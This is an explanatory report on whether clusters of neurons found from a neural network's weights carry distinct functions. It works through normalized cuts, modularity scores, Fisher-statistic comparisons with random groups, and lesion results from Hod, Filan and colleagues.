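# Do clusters of neurons found from a network's wiring perform distinct functions?

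## What a cluster of neurons is, and what it would mean for it to have a function

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. Nobody decides what any particular neuron will do, and the trained network's many weights have no labels.

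One way to look for order in that table is to treat the network as a graph, split it into clusters of strongly connected neurons, and ask whether each cluster has its own function. This appeals to safety researchers because people can inspect a modular system one module at a time and combine what they learn to understand the whole, as *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) points out. If wiring reveals function, engineers could also use a network's weights to find parts worth inspecting, without running the network or guessing which inputs would activate a troubling part.

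### From a network to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a strength. Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node and draw an edge wherever a weight links two neurons in adjacent layers. Each edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight, so a weight that suppresses a neuron connects it as strongly as an equally large weight that excites it. The graph also omits the biases and the direction in which signals flow.

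The method changes slightly for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. These networks slide each filter across the whole image to produce a map of responses, called a channel. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as one node. The weights between two channels form a small grid, often three by three, called a kernel. The edge between the channels has a weight equal to the kernel's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

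As an example, a toy network has two inputs (I1, I2), four hidden neurons (H1 to H4) and two outputs (O1, O2), and every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The neurons form two groups, one with I1, H1, H2 and O1 and the other with I2, H3, H4 and O2. Connections within a group have weights of size 0.9, and connections between the groups have weights of size 0.1. The network therefore has eight strong edges and eight weak ones, and the sizes of all their weights add up to 8.

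### Cutting the graph

The toy network's two clusters are visible by eye, but finding clusters in a network with thousands of neurons requires a score for how good a division is. Minimizing the total weight of the edges that the division cuts fails in practice because it often just separates a single node from the rest, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. Suppose the toy network had a third output, attached only to H1 by a weight of 0.1. Separating that output would cut a total weight of only 0.1, while separating the two clusters would cut 0.8.

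The remedy is to divide what each cluster loses by what it has. The *normalized cut*, or n-cut, of a division into clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$ is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that run from cluster $X_i$ to the rest of the network. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the degrees of the cluster's neurons, and a neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges. A lone neuron loses all its edges when it becomes a cluster, so it always adds a full 1 to the score. Isolating the stray output therefore gives an n-cut of about 1.01, and separating the two families gives about 0.20. (Von Luxburg puts a factor of one half before the sum. This halves every value and changes no ranking.)

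Filan and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading. Snip every edge in the middle, so that each neuron holds a handful of stubs. Pick a cluster at random, then pick one of its stubs with probability proportional to its strength. The chance that this stub came from an edge leaving the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$. In the original eight-neuron network each family has a volume of 8 and loses 0.8, so the n-cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the chance is 10 percent. Other divisions do much worse:

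| Division of the toy network | Strength cut | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1, H1, H2, O1 / I2, H3, H4, O2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| I1, H1, H3, O1 / I2, H2, H4, O2 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| I1 / all the others | 2.0 | 1.14 | −0.03 |
| H1, H2, H3, H4 / I1, I2, O1, O2 | 8.0 | 2.00 | −0.50 |

(The last column is a different score, which comes up below.)

Even eight neurons can be split into two groups in 127 ways, and finding the split with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently on large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. It gives each neuron $i$ a number $f_i$, choosing the numbers to minimize the sum of $w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2$ over all edges, where $w_{ij}$ is the edge's strength. The sum is zero if every neuron has the same number, but that doesn't divide the neurons, so the method rules out this solution and fixes the scale of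 the numbers. The best remaining assignment gives strongly connected neurons similar numbers. It is the eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D-A)$, with the second-smallest eigenvalue, where $A$ is the table of edge strengths and $D$ is the diagonal table of degrees. For $k$ clusters, the algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and then uses k-means to group neurons whose coordinates are close together.

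In the toy network, the second eigenvector is exactly +1 on one family and −1 on the other, and its eigenvalue, 0.2, equals the n-cut. In general, though, von Luxburg warns that there is no guarantee that the solution to the easier problem is close to the solution to the original one. On certain ladder-shaped graphs, an unnormalized version of the method cuts more and more edges as the ladder grows, although cutting two would always be enough. The normalized version can also give odd results. When Filan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on large weights, they occasionally got an n-cut near zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks because the score did not reflect how most of the neurons were wired.

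### Fewer edges than expected

A low cut does not make a natural group. Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, gives the example of a mesh of 547 points, which a spectral method splits into near-equal halves by cutting only 46 edges, although nothing about the mesh suggests two communities. Newman's view is that the number of edges between groups should be lower than chance would produce. The *modularity score* Q expresses this from the other side, as the share of connection inside groups minus the share that one would expect there:

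$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-P_{ij}\right]\delta(g_i,g_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the connection between nodes $i$ and $j$, $m$ is the total of all connections, and $\delta(g_i,g_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. $P_{ij}$ is the connection expected by chance, which Newman sets to $k_ik_j/2m$, where $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$. This corresponds to a network in which every node keeps its degree but the connections are otherwise random. *A New Metric for Quality of Network Community Structure* (2015) gives the same formula for weighted graphs, with sums of edge strengths in place of counts of edges.

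*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives a form that is easier to calculate by hand, $Q=\sum_k(e_{kk}-a_k^2)$, where $e_{kk}$ is the fraction of all connection that lies inside group $k$ and $a_k$ is the group's share of all edge ends. Each family in the toy network contains 3.6 of the total strength of 8, or 0.45, and half of all edge ends, so Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity*, random wiring gives a Q near 0, and Q approaches $1-1/k$ for $k$ equal groups with no links between them. The maximum for two groups is therefore 0.5.

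In the formula, $A$ can hold any measure of similarity between neurons instead of weights. For example, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports a Q of 0.375 computed from the correlations between neurons' activities. A Q computed from activity measures something different from a Q computed from weights, even if the two values are similar.

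### Two things called a cluster

The last row of the table has all the hidden neurons in one group, and its score is the worst possible because neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network share no edge. H1 and H2 belong together only because both have strong links to I1 and O1. A group within one layer is connected through its neighbours in the layers before and after, or in a deep network through a longer chain of such links. Q handles this badly because its random network would have a connection of 0.25 between H1 and H2. It then penalises the group for lacking that connection, even though the architecture makes it impossible.

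Researchers have dealt with this in two ways, and "cluster" is used for both. Filan and colleagues look for neurons with strong links to one another across layers, so a cluster is something like a channel from the network's input to its output. {I1, H1, H2, O1} is one such cluster. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) examine these clusters one layer at a time, because layers at different depths tend to develop different representations. They call the part of a cluster that lies in a single layer, such as {H1, H2}, a *subcluster*.

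Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, group the neurons of each layer directly by how similar their connections are. They first count two neurons as connected only if the size of the weight between them reaches a threshold. They then assume that each group in a layer has one set of probabilities for where its incoming connections come from and another for where its outgoing connections lead. The method starts with random probabilities. It uses each neuron's connections to calculate how likely the neuron is to belong to each group, then recalculates the groups' probabilities from those memberships, and repeats both steps 200 times. It then assigns each neuron to its most probable group. To make Q meaningful for a layered network, they replace the connection between two neurons with the number of neighbours they share.

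They tested the method on a case with a known answer. They generated data from three separate small networks and trained one network of 45 inputs, 45 hidden neurons and 45 outputs on all of it at once. The method recovered the three parts. When they added up to seven bundles of links between the source networks, the method still separated the parts almost correctly, but it failed with eight or more.

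In the toy network, both approaches put H1 with H2 and H3 with H4. They can differ on a hidden neuron with a strong link from I1 and a strong link to O2. Watanabe and colleagues' method could give this neuron its own group, since no other neuron has that pattern, while spectral clustering into two groups has to put it with either H1 and H2 or H3 and H4. Both approaches produce *structural clusters*, because the weights alone determine the clusters.

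### What it would mean for a cluster to have a function

*Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023), a survey of the field, notes that "modularity" has no universally agreed definition. Some researchers use the word to mean that modules interact little, while others mean that people can reuse or replace them. This report is about *functional specialization*, the degree to which a group of neurons carries out one sub-task that other groups do not.

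Hod and colleagues approach it by imagining a perfectly specialized network, which would meet three conditions:

1. Each sub-task is necessary for good performance on the overall task.
2. Each sub-task sits in one group of neurons only.
3. Each group carries out only one sub-task.

Checking these conditions directly would require a person to recognize the sub-tasks, so Hod and colleagues look for consequences that a computer can measure. If a sub-task is necessary and only one group performs it, removing that group should lower the network's accuracy. They call a group *important* if its removal has this effect. They test for it with a *lesion*, also called an ablation, in which they disable the chosen neurons in the trained network by setting every weight into and out of them to zero, then measure how far accuracy falls.

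If a group has only one sub-task, its neurons should all respond strongly to inputs with the features that matter for that sub-task. Hod and colleagues call this *coherence*. One test of it is *feature visualization*, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image to activate the chosen neurons as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly activate the whole group, the neurons probably detect related things. Lesions can also provide evidence about coherence by showing whether damaging the group affects some classes of image more than others. For both tests, Hod and colleagues compare the group with random groups of neurons from the same layer.

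These inferences go from the ideal to the measurement, and it is risky to infer the ideal from the measurement. A group that handles five sub-tasks is also important, and a group of near-copies of one neuron is trivially coherent. A group that performs a necessary sub-task will also look unimportant if another group can do the same work, since a lesion removes only one of the two copies. Hod and colleagues present the two measures as proxies, useful for finding groups that deserve a closer look, and say that their approach does not identify which sub-task a group performs.

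A *double dissociation* is more demanding evidence. A lesion to group A harms task A and spares task B, while a lesion to group B does the reverse. Either half alone is weak evidence, because the harmed task may be more fragile and suffer from almost any damage. In the toy network, disabling H1 and H2 removes 90 percent of the weight that enters O1 and 10 percent of the weight that enters O2, and disabling H3 and H4 does the opposite. If O1 and O2 were the outputs for two different tasks, this wiring would predict a double dissociation, but testing the prediction would require running the network.

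### Why a cluster need not have a job

Finding clusters in a network's wiring doesn't show that they perform distinct functions, because a graph can have clusters whatever those clusters do. The clusters may not even reflect real structure in the graph. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that partitioning methods produce the number of groups the user asks for even if the graph has no such structure. A high Q by itself doesn't rule this out, because chance fluctuations can give a purely random graph a division with a very high Q, according to *Quality functions in community detection* (2007).

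Filan and colleagues therefore compared trained networks with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. Many of the trained networks divided into clusters more cleanly than their shuffled copies, though by modest margins. The researchers trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits with dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and then pruned away 90 percent of the weights. With 12 clusters, the average n-cut was 8.35, against 9.25 for the shuffled copies. Dividing these values by 12 shows that about 70 percent of the edge strength at an average cluster leads out of it, compared with 77 percent after shuffling. For VGG-16, a much larger network for classifying photographs, the figures are 65 and 68 percent, so the clusters in these trained networks are much less separate than those in the toy example.

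Some evidence suggests that the clusters reflect the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, the answer was the last digit of their sum, a task that lends itself to processing each half separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit, and that digit was the answer. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies in the first version and only 0.11 below in the second. But when pictures of clothing replaced the digits, the two gaps differed little (0.41 and 0.35).

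But in another experiment, they trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, a task that a network can only memorize. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and each was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. The difference was about as large as for networks that had learned real images. Memorizing 3,000 arbitrary answers has no obvious meaningful sub-tasks. Clusters in the wiring seem to come with learning of any kind, so their presence is poor evidence that a network has divided its task in a way people could understand.

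The graph can also change while the function stays the same. For example, suppose a hidden ReLU neuron has a weight of 1 from I1 and a weight of 1 to O2. If we multiply its incoming weight and its bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network will give the same output for every input. But the neuron's edge to I1 is now a hundred times as strong as its edge to O2, so clustering will tend to place it with I1. The opposite scaling will tend to place it with O2. Filan and colleagues correct for this when they train networks to be clusterable, because such rescaling would lower the n-cut without making a network more modular "in any real sense".

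Finally, each edge describes only one step of a computation that takes many. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that modular structure brings modular function only if the longer paths through a network also respect the boundaries between modules. In the toy network, 10 percent of the connection strength crosses between the families at each step, and this crossing accumulates. If we multiply the absolute weights along each path, 18 percent of the total from I1 to the outputs ends at O2. If the same pattern continued for ten layers, 45 percent would end in the wrong family. Signs and nonlinearities could make the true mixing smaller or larger. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) notes that even complete separation in the architecture does not guarantee that modules acquire meaningful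 roles. Experiments on networks with separation built into their wiring have also found that a moderate Q need not bring specialization.

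## Comparing a cluster with random groups of neurons

Filan and colleagues compare a trained network with shuffled copies to test whether its wiring is more clustered than chance would make it. This comparison can't show whether the clusters matter, because a network with shuffled weights no longer performs its task. Hod and colleagues therefore leave the weights unshuffled and compare a subcluster with random groups of neurons on some measure, such as how far accuracy falls when they lesion each group. Their lesion and feature-visualization tests share this design, so any weakness in it affects both.

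### Four ways to divide a network

Hod and colleagues divided each network into clusters in four ways. They measured the connection between two neurons either by the size of the weight or by how closely the neurons' activities were correlated. With each measure, they applied spectral clustering either to the whole network at once or to one layer at a time, using that layer's connections to neighbouring layers.

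To compute the correlations, they recorded each neuron's sum before ReLU on a set of images. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so detects any relationship that consistently rises or falls, even if it is not linear. They squared the result, which discards its sign. Only the partitions based on weights produce structural clusters. The partitions based on activity require running the network, and are used to check how much a researcher loses by looking at weights alone.

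Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When clustering layer by layer, they gave each layer as many clusters as the whole-network method had produced in that layer. They also tried 8 and 12 clusters on one mid-sized network, and most of the conclusions stayed the same.

### Nineteen random groups and a ranking

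Lesioning fifty neurons usually does more harm than lesioning five, and some layers are more fragile than others. For each subcluster, Hod and colleagues therefore drew 19 random control groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer. They skipped subclusters that had only one neuron or filled a whole layer.

The subcluster and its 19 control groups can be ranked from most to least important (or coherent). If the subcluster is no different from a random group, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has a 5 percent chance of ranking first. Ranking first is the strongest evidence a single subcluster can provide. In a network with 60 subclusters, about three should rank first by chance alone, so the results from all the subclusters need to be combined.

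Hod and colleagues turn each place into a percentile at the middle of its twentieth of the scale. First place becomes 0.025, second place 0.075, and last place 0.975. A low percentile always means more importance or coherence. The *Fisher statistic* of a network with $n$ subclusters is the average of minus the natural logarithm of their percentiles:

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

| Place among 20 | Percentile | Contribution, −ln p |
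|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| 7 | 0.325 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.03 |

If percentiles could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the average contribution would be exactly 1. With only 20 possible values, it is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}-\ln\frac{2k-1}{40}\approx 0.983$$

This is the null value of 0.98 that Hod and colleagues give. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from first place, which covers p from 0 to 0.05. The average of −ln p over that range is 4.00, but the midpoint gives only 3.69 because it misses the very large values close to zero. A centred percentile is a kind of mid-p-value, and Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015) prove more generally, in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, that the average of −ln p for mid-p-values can never exceed 1 when there is no real effect.

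Because of the logarithm, a subcluster in first place affects the statistic more than one in last place. First place adds 2.71 more than the null value and last place adds 0.96 less, so one first place outweighs two last places. *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust* (2021) cites a similar rule for ordinary p-values, that anything below 0.37 pushes Fisher's method towards significance.

### Turning the statistic into a p-value

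A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the subclusters are no different from random groups. To calculate it, Hod and colleagues multiply the Fisher statistic by $2n$ and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the proof. If $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $-\ln p$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Doubling it gives a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom, and the sum of $n$ independent variables of this kind is a chi-squared variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom.

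The centred percentiles are not quite uniform, but this should make the test conservative. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues prove that Fisher's method produces no more false positives than its significance level allows when it combines many independent mid-p-values with the same distribution.

For the smaller networks, Hod and colleagues trained five copies with the same settings and calculated a p-value for each. They averaged the five p-values and calculated the probability that the mean of five uniform random numbers would be that low. If the mean is $m$ and no greater than 0.2, this probability is $(5m)^5/120$, so five networks with p-values of 0.2 give a pooled p-value of 0.008. They chose this method because one extreme network has less influence on the result. If one network had a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four had 0.5, Fisher's method would give a pooled p-value of about 0.008,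 while averaging would give 0.22.

Their main results include 80 such tests, some of which would pass by luck. They corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, here to 5 percent. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies $p_j\le 0.05\,j/80$, where $j$ is its position in the list. Forty tests passed, which put the threshold at 0.025. For a set of five networks, a pooled p-value of 0.025 corresponds to an average p-value of about 0.25 across the networks, so a set can pass even if none of its networks would pass alone.

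### When the typical cluster and the best clusters disagree

Ranks don't show how large a difference is. For that, Hod and colleagues use an *effect measure*, the average over subclusters of

$$\frac{2x}{x+m}$$

where $x$ is the subcluster's score and $m$ is the mean score of its random groups. The result lies between 0 and 2, and a subcluster that matches the random mean gets 1. They avoid the simpler ratio $x/m$ because $m$ can be zero. Close to 1, the distance from 1 is about half the relative difference, so 1.05 means a score about 10 percent above the random mean.

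The two summaries can point in opposite directions. Suppose a network has eight subclusters, of which four rank first among their random groups and four rank last:

| Subclusters | Percentile | −ln p | x/m | 2x/(x+m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four strong | 0.025 | 3.69 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| Four weak | 0.975 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.50 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The Fisher statistic is 1.86, almost twice its null value. Multiplied by 16, it gives 29.7, and a chi-squared variable with 16 degrees of freedom is at least that large about 2 percent of the time. By this test the subclusters are significantly more important than random groups, yet the effect measure of 0.69 suggests that the average subcluster is less important. The two measures can also disagree for real networks. One set in the lesion tests had a Fisher statistic of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.68.

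Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive, because the partition has found some groups that stand out even though the typical group does not. This is reasonable if the aim is to find candidates for closer study. A significant Fisher statistic is evidence that more subclusters rank near the top than expected by chance. It doesn't show which ones do, and it can't support the claim that a network consists of specialized parts, since half of its clusters could rank last. An effect measure above 1 supports a claim about the average subcluster, but a few very important subclusters could produce it.

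An effect measure below 1 is harder to interpret, because random groups themselves can average less than 1. Suppose lesioning nine in ten random groups lowers the network's accuracy by half a point, and lesioning the tenth lowers it by 5.5 points. The mean is 1 point, but the formula gives 0.67 for the common groups and 1.69 for the rare ones, so a randomly chosen group scores 0.77 on average. Damage from real lesions can be skewed like this. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) lesioned sets of neurons in a language model for code and compared each set with 200 random sets of the same size. The damage from the random sets was long-tailed, so Wilam did not use its spread as a unit of measurement. With only 19 random groups, $m$ can also depend heavily on whether the sample includes one of the rare, damaging groups.

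The standard errors also need careful interpretation. Filan (2024) explains in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that they are calculated by treating each effect measure as an estimate for all the networks that the same training could produce. But Hod and colleagues had only one copy of each ImageNet network, so they couldn't measure how much such networks vary.

### What the random groups do not match

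Each random group is the same size as the subcluster and comes from the same layer, but its neurons can differ from the subcluster's in how strongly they are connected and how active they are. Hod and colleagues do not list this problem among their study's limitations, and the example below is a thought experiment.

Suppose a layer has ten strong neurons and ten weak ones, none of which work together. Lesioning a strong neuron lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, lesioning a weak one has no effect, and the losses add up. If clustering happens to put the strong neurons in one group and the weak ones in the other, lesioning the strong group lowers accuracy by 2 points. A random group of ten contains about five strong neurons, so lesioning it lowers accuracy by about 1 point. The strong group will almost certainly rank first, since a random draw would pick all ten strong neurons only once in about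 185,000 tries. The weak group will rank last. Four such layers give a Fisher statistic of 1.86 and an effect measure of 0.67, almost the same as in the table, although no group has a function of its own.

It is uncertain whether spectral clustering sorts neurons like this. The normalized cut divides by each cluster's total connection strength, so it does not specifically look for strong neurons, but the method doesn't make clusters equally strong either. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that strength matters. Adding a fixed amount to the largest tenth of the weights in an image classifier lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. However, at most about a quarter of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by individual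 effect on accuracy, compared with the tenth expected by chance. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance, but large enough differences in size could still bias a comparison between groups. The paper studied single weights, so the size of the bias for whole neurons remains unknown.

Researchers who lesion language models have since used stricter controls. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a control for removing 1,000 chosen weights, which sorts the weights in each matrix into ten bins by size and draws as many random weights from each bin as the chosen set has there. A similar control for clusters would sort a layer's neurons into bins by total connection strength and draw as many random neurons from each bin as the cluster has there. Controls can also match the amount of activity that a lesion removes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*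 (2026) does this by adding random features to the control set until their combined contribution is about as large as that of the features under test. Researchers can also test whether strength explains a lesion's effect by lesioning the neurons with the largest weights, as in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026).

Matching works only if there are comparable neurons outside the group, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out in a study of single channels with exceptionally large values. The imaginary layer has none, because the cluster contains every strong neuron. Large subclusters are also hard to compare with random groups, because the two overlap so much. If a subcluster holds 200 of a layer's 256 neurons, a random group of 200 will share about 156 of them.

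Activity matters most for feature visualization, where the score is the total size of the group's activations on the best image found. The tenfold rescaling of a ReLU neuron described earlier would make that neuron's contribution to the score ten times as large without changing the network's output. A group of rescaled neurons could therefore score higher than the random groups it is compared with, even if its neurons respond to nothing in common. Rescaling would not change the result of a lesion.

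Redundancy could affect both tests. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their methods will probably group near-copies of a neuron, which are trivially coherent. Lesioning such a group removes every copy at once, whereas lesioning a random group may remove one copy and leave others that perform the same function.

### Subclusters are not independent

The chi-squared calculation assumes that the percentiles are independent, but subclusters from one partition belong to the same network. Subclusters in neighbouring layers can be strongly linked parts of the same cluster, so damage to either may disrupt the same computation. Their percentiles would then tend to rise and fall together. *Multiple testing* says that Fisher's method often gives too many false alarms in this situation, and *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) notes that ignoring dependence often severely distorts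 the error rate.

In an extreme case, the eight subclusters in the example would form four pairs, with identical percentiles within each pair. The Fisher statistic would still be 1.86, but it would be based on only four independent results, so the correct p-value would be about 0.06 instead of 0.02. Dependence can also make the test more conservative, because subclusters in the same layer share no neurons, so if one contains the most important neurons, the others cannot.

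Without an estimate of both effects, results close to the 0.025 threshold deserve little weight. Many of the p-values that Hod and colleagues report are far smaller, some below one in a billion, and modest dependence would not raise those above the threshold. One could avoid the assumption by randomly reassigning all the neurons in each layer to groups of the original sizes, calculating the Fisher statistic for each random partition, and comparing the real partition's statistic with those values.

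## Lesion tests of whether clusters matter

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the papers by Filan and colleagues and by Hod and colleagues, reports early lesion tests on clusters found from weights. The experiment split a small clothing-image classifier into ten clusters and lesioned one subcluster at a time. A subcluster counted as important if it made up at least 5 percent of its layer, and if lesioning it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than lesioning any of 100 random groups did. Some subclusters met all three conditions. Many others did more damage than their random groups but reduced accuracy by less than a point, so their effect was statistically clear but too small to matter in practice.

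Hod and colleagues set no such minimum. They relied on the Fisher statistic and the effect measure, and extended the test to much larger networks.

### Two measures of damage

Hod and colleagues measure a subcluster's importance by the fall in accuracy on test images when they disable it. Their other lesion measure concerns coherence. If $\Delta_i(c)$ is the fall in accuracy on images of class $i$ after a lesion to subcluster $c$, the *class range* is

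$$R(c)=\max_i\Delta_i(c)-\min_i\Delta_i(c)$$

Suppose a network classifies images from ten equally sized classes. One lesion lowers accuracy on cats by 40 points and doesn't affect the other classes, while another lowers accuracy on every class by 4 points. Both lower overall accuracy by 4 points, but the class range, which is the largest drop minus the smallest, is 40 for the first lesion and 0 for the second. A wide range would suggest that the lesioned neurons work together to label particular classes.

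Hod and colleagues ran both tests on five kinds of network. The simplest was a multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. It had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and classified handwritten digits from MNIST with about 98 percent accuracy. A small convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels each did the same task. A VGG network with 13 convolutional layers sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 83 to 87 percent accuracy. For ImageNet, they used pretrained versions of VGG-16 and ResNet18, which has shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers.

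These are the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network:

| Network | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect measure | Class range: Fisher statistic | Class range: effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perceptron | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| MNIST convolutional | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet VGG-16 | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
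| ImageNet ResNet18 | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

### Important clusters and unimportant ones

All five Fisher statistics for importance are well above the null value of 0.98, and the largest p-value is 0.0003. The other three ways of dividing the networks gave similar results. In 19 of the 20 combinations of network and method, significantly more subclusters ranked highly than would be expected by chance.

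The effect measures are less consistent. In the MNIST perceptron and VGG-16, lesioning the average subcluster did more damage than lesioning random neurons. If all subclusters were alike, the damage would be about 27 percent above the random mean in the perceptron and about 50 percent above it in VGG-16. But only 5 of the 20 combinations had an effect measure more than two standard errors above 1, and four of those came from VGG-16.

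In the CIFAR-10 network the two measures disagree, which can happen when subclusters are very unequal. For example, 40 percent of the subclusters might rank first, each causing 1.5 times as much damage as its random groups when lesioned, while the other 60 percent rank last, each causing a fifth as much. The Fisher statistic would then be 1.50 and the effect measure 0.68, the values Hod and colleagues found. In such a network some clusters matter a lot, but the typical one matters less than the same number of random neurons.

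ResNet18 shows the same pattern more weakly. Its effect measure of 0.93 is less than two standard errors below 1, and random groups can also average below 1 when damage is skewed. Some of its subclusters fairly clearly stand out, but it is much less clear that the typical one scores below a random group.

### Could inactive neurons explain the pattern?

Neurons that do almost nothing could produce the CIFAR-10 result. This would be an extreme case of the earlier example, in which clustering separates strong neurons from weak ones. If training leaves some of a layer's channels with weights close to zero, and clustering groups these idle channels together, lesioning that group would change nothing. The group would rank last and add 0 to the effect measure, while the clusters of working channels would look important by comparison.

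The reported totals are consistent with this. If 38 percent of the subclusters were idle, the rest would need an average effect measure of 1.10 and a Fisher statistic of 2.40 to produce those totals. Both values are close to those for the MNIST perceptron and VGG-16.

There is also some indirect evidence. Hod and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on large weights, which tends to shrink weights that the network doesn't need. Filan and colleagues sometimes found disconnected groups of neurons after training with such a penalty, and the 2020 forerunner excluded neurons with no remaining weights from its clustering. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, mention channels with no activity in some CIFAR-10 networks. They also cite pruning research in which the size of a channel's weights predicted how much its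 removal mattered, so sorting channels by weight size alone could create differences in importance. The CIFAR-10 effect measures are lower for clusters based on weights (0.68 and 0.81) than for clusters based on activity (0.93 and 0.96).

Hod and colleagues also trained versions of this network without the weight penalty or dropout, and report an effect measure of 1.03 for importance. This would fit the explanation, since these versions should have fewer idle channels. However, all 16 Fisher statistics and effect measures in their lesion results for these versions also appear in their feature-visualization results, so one set was almost certainly copied by mistake. The standard errors for importance (0.003 to 0.007) are closer to those from visualization tests on the original network (0.004 to 0.011) than to those from its lesion tests (0.030 to 0.066), so the 1.03 may not come from lesions.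 A better check would be to remove idle channels before clustering and before drawing the random groups.

### Damage to particular classes

Most clusters did not specialize by class. The effect measure for class range was below 1 in all 20 combinations, so damaging the average subcluster affected classes more evenly than damaging random groups did. In VGG-16, the subclusters were unusually important, but the effects of damaging them varied unusually little across classes. Only two Fisher statistics were significant, both for CIFAR-10 clusters based on weights.

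The stronger of these two exceptions, with a Fisher statistic of 2.12 and an effect measure of 0.41, is hard to interpret as specialization. A subcluster that ranks first has a wider range than any of its random groups, so its range is above their mean and its effect measure is at least 1. Since the average effect measure is 0.41, at most about 41 percent of the subclusters can have ranked first, which would account for about 1.5 of the Fisher statistic. The rest must come from subclusters that ranked fairly high even though their ranges were far below the random mean. This could happen if a few random groups caused extremely uneven damage and pulled up the mean, or if many lesions did almost nothing and the ranking depended on ties. When Hod and colleagues used 8 clusters instead of 16, the effect measure was even lower relative to the Fisher statistic, at 0.27 compared with 1.94.

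The range can mislead because it depends on only two classes, the most and the least damaged. Suppose a network is 90 percent accurate on every class, and a lesion makes it label every image "cat". Accuracy rises by 10 points on cats and falls by 90 on every other class. The range is then 100 points, even though the lesioned neurons might have had nothing to do with cats.

A narrow range doesn't show that a group lacks a function either. Hod and colleagues also trained perceptrons to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. A group of neurons that processes only the left digit would be perfectly specialized, but lesioning it would harm all ten classes about equally because every answer depends equally on that digit. Early layers of an image classifier may also detect edges and textures that many classes share. Class is a fair stand-in for function only if different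 neurons handle different classes, and there is little reason to expect that before the last layers.

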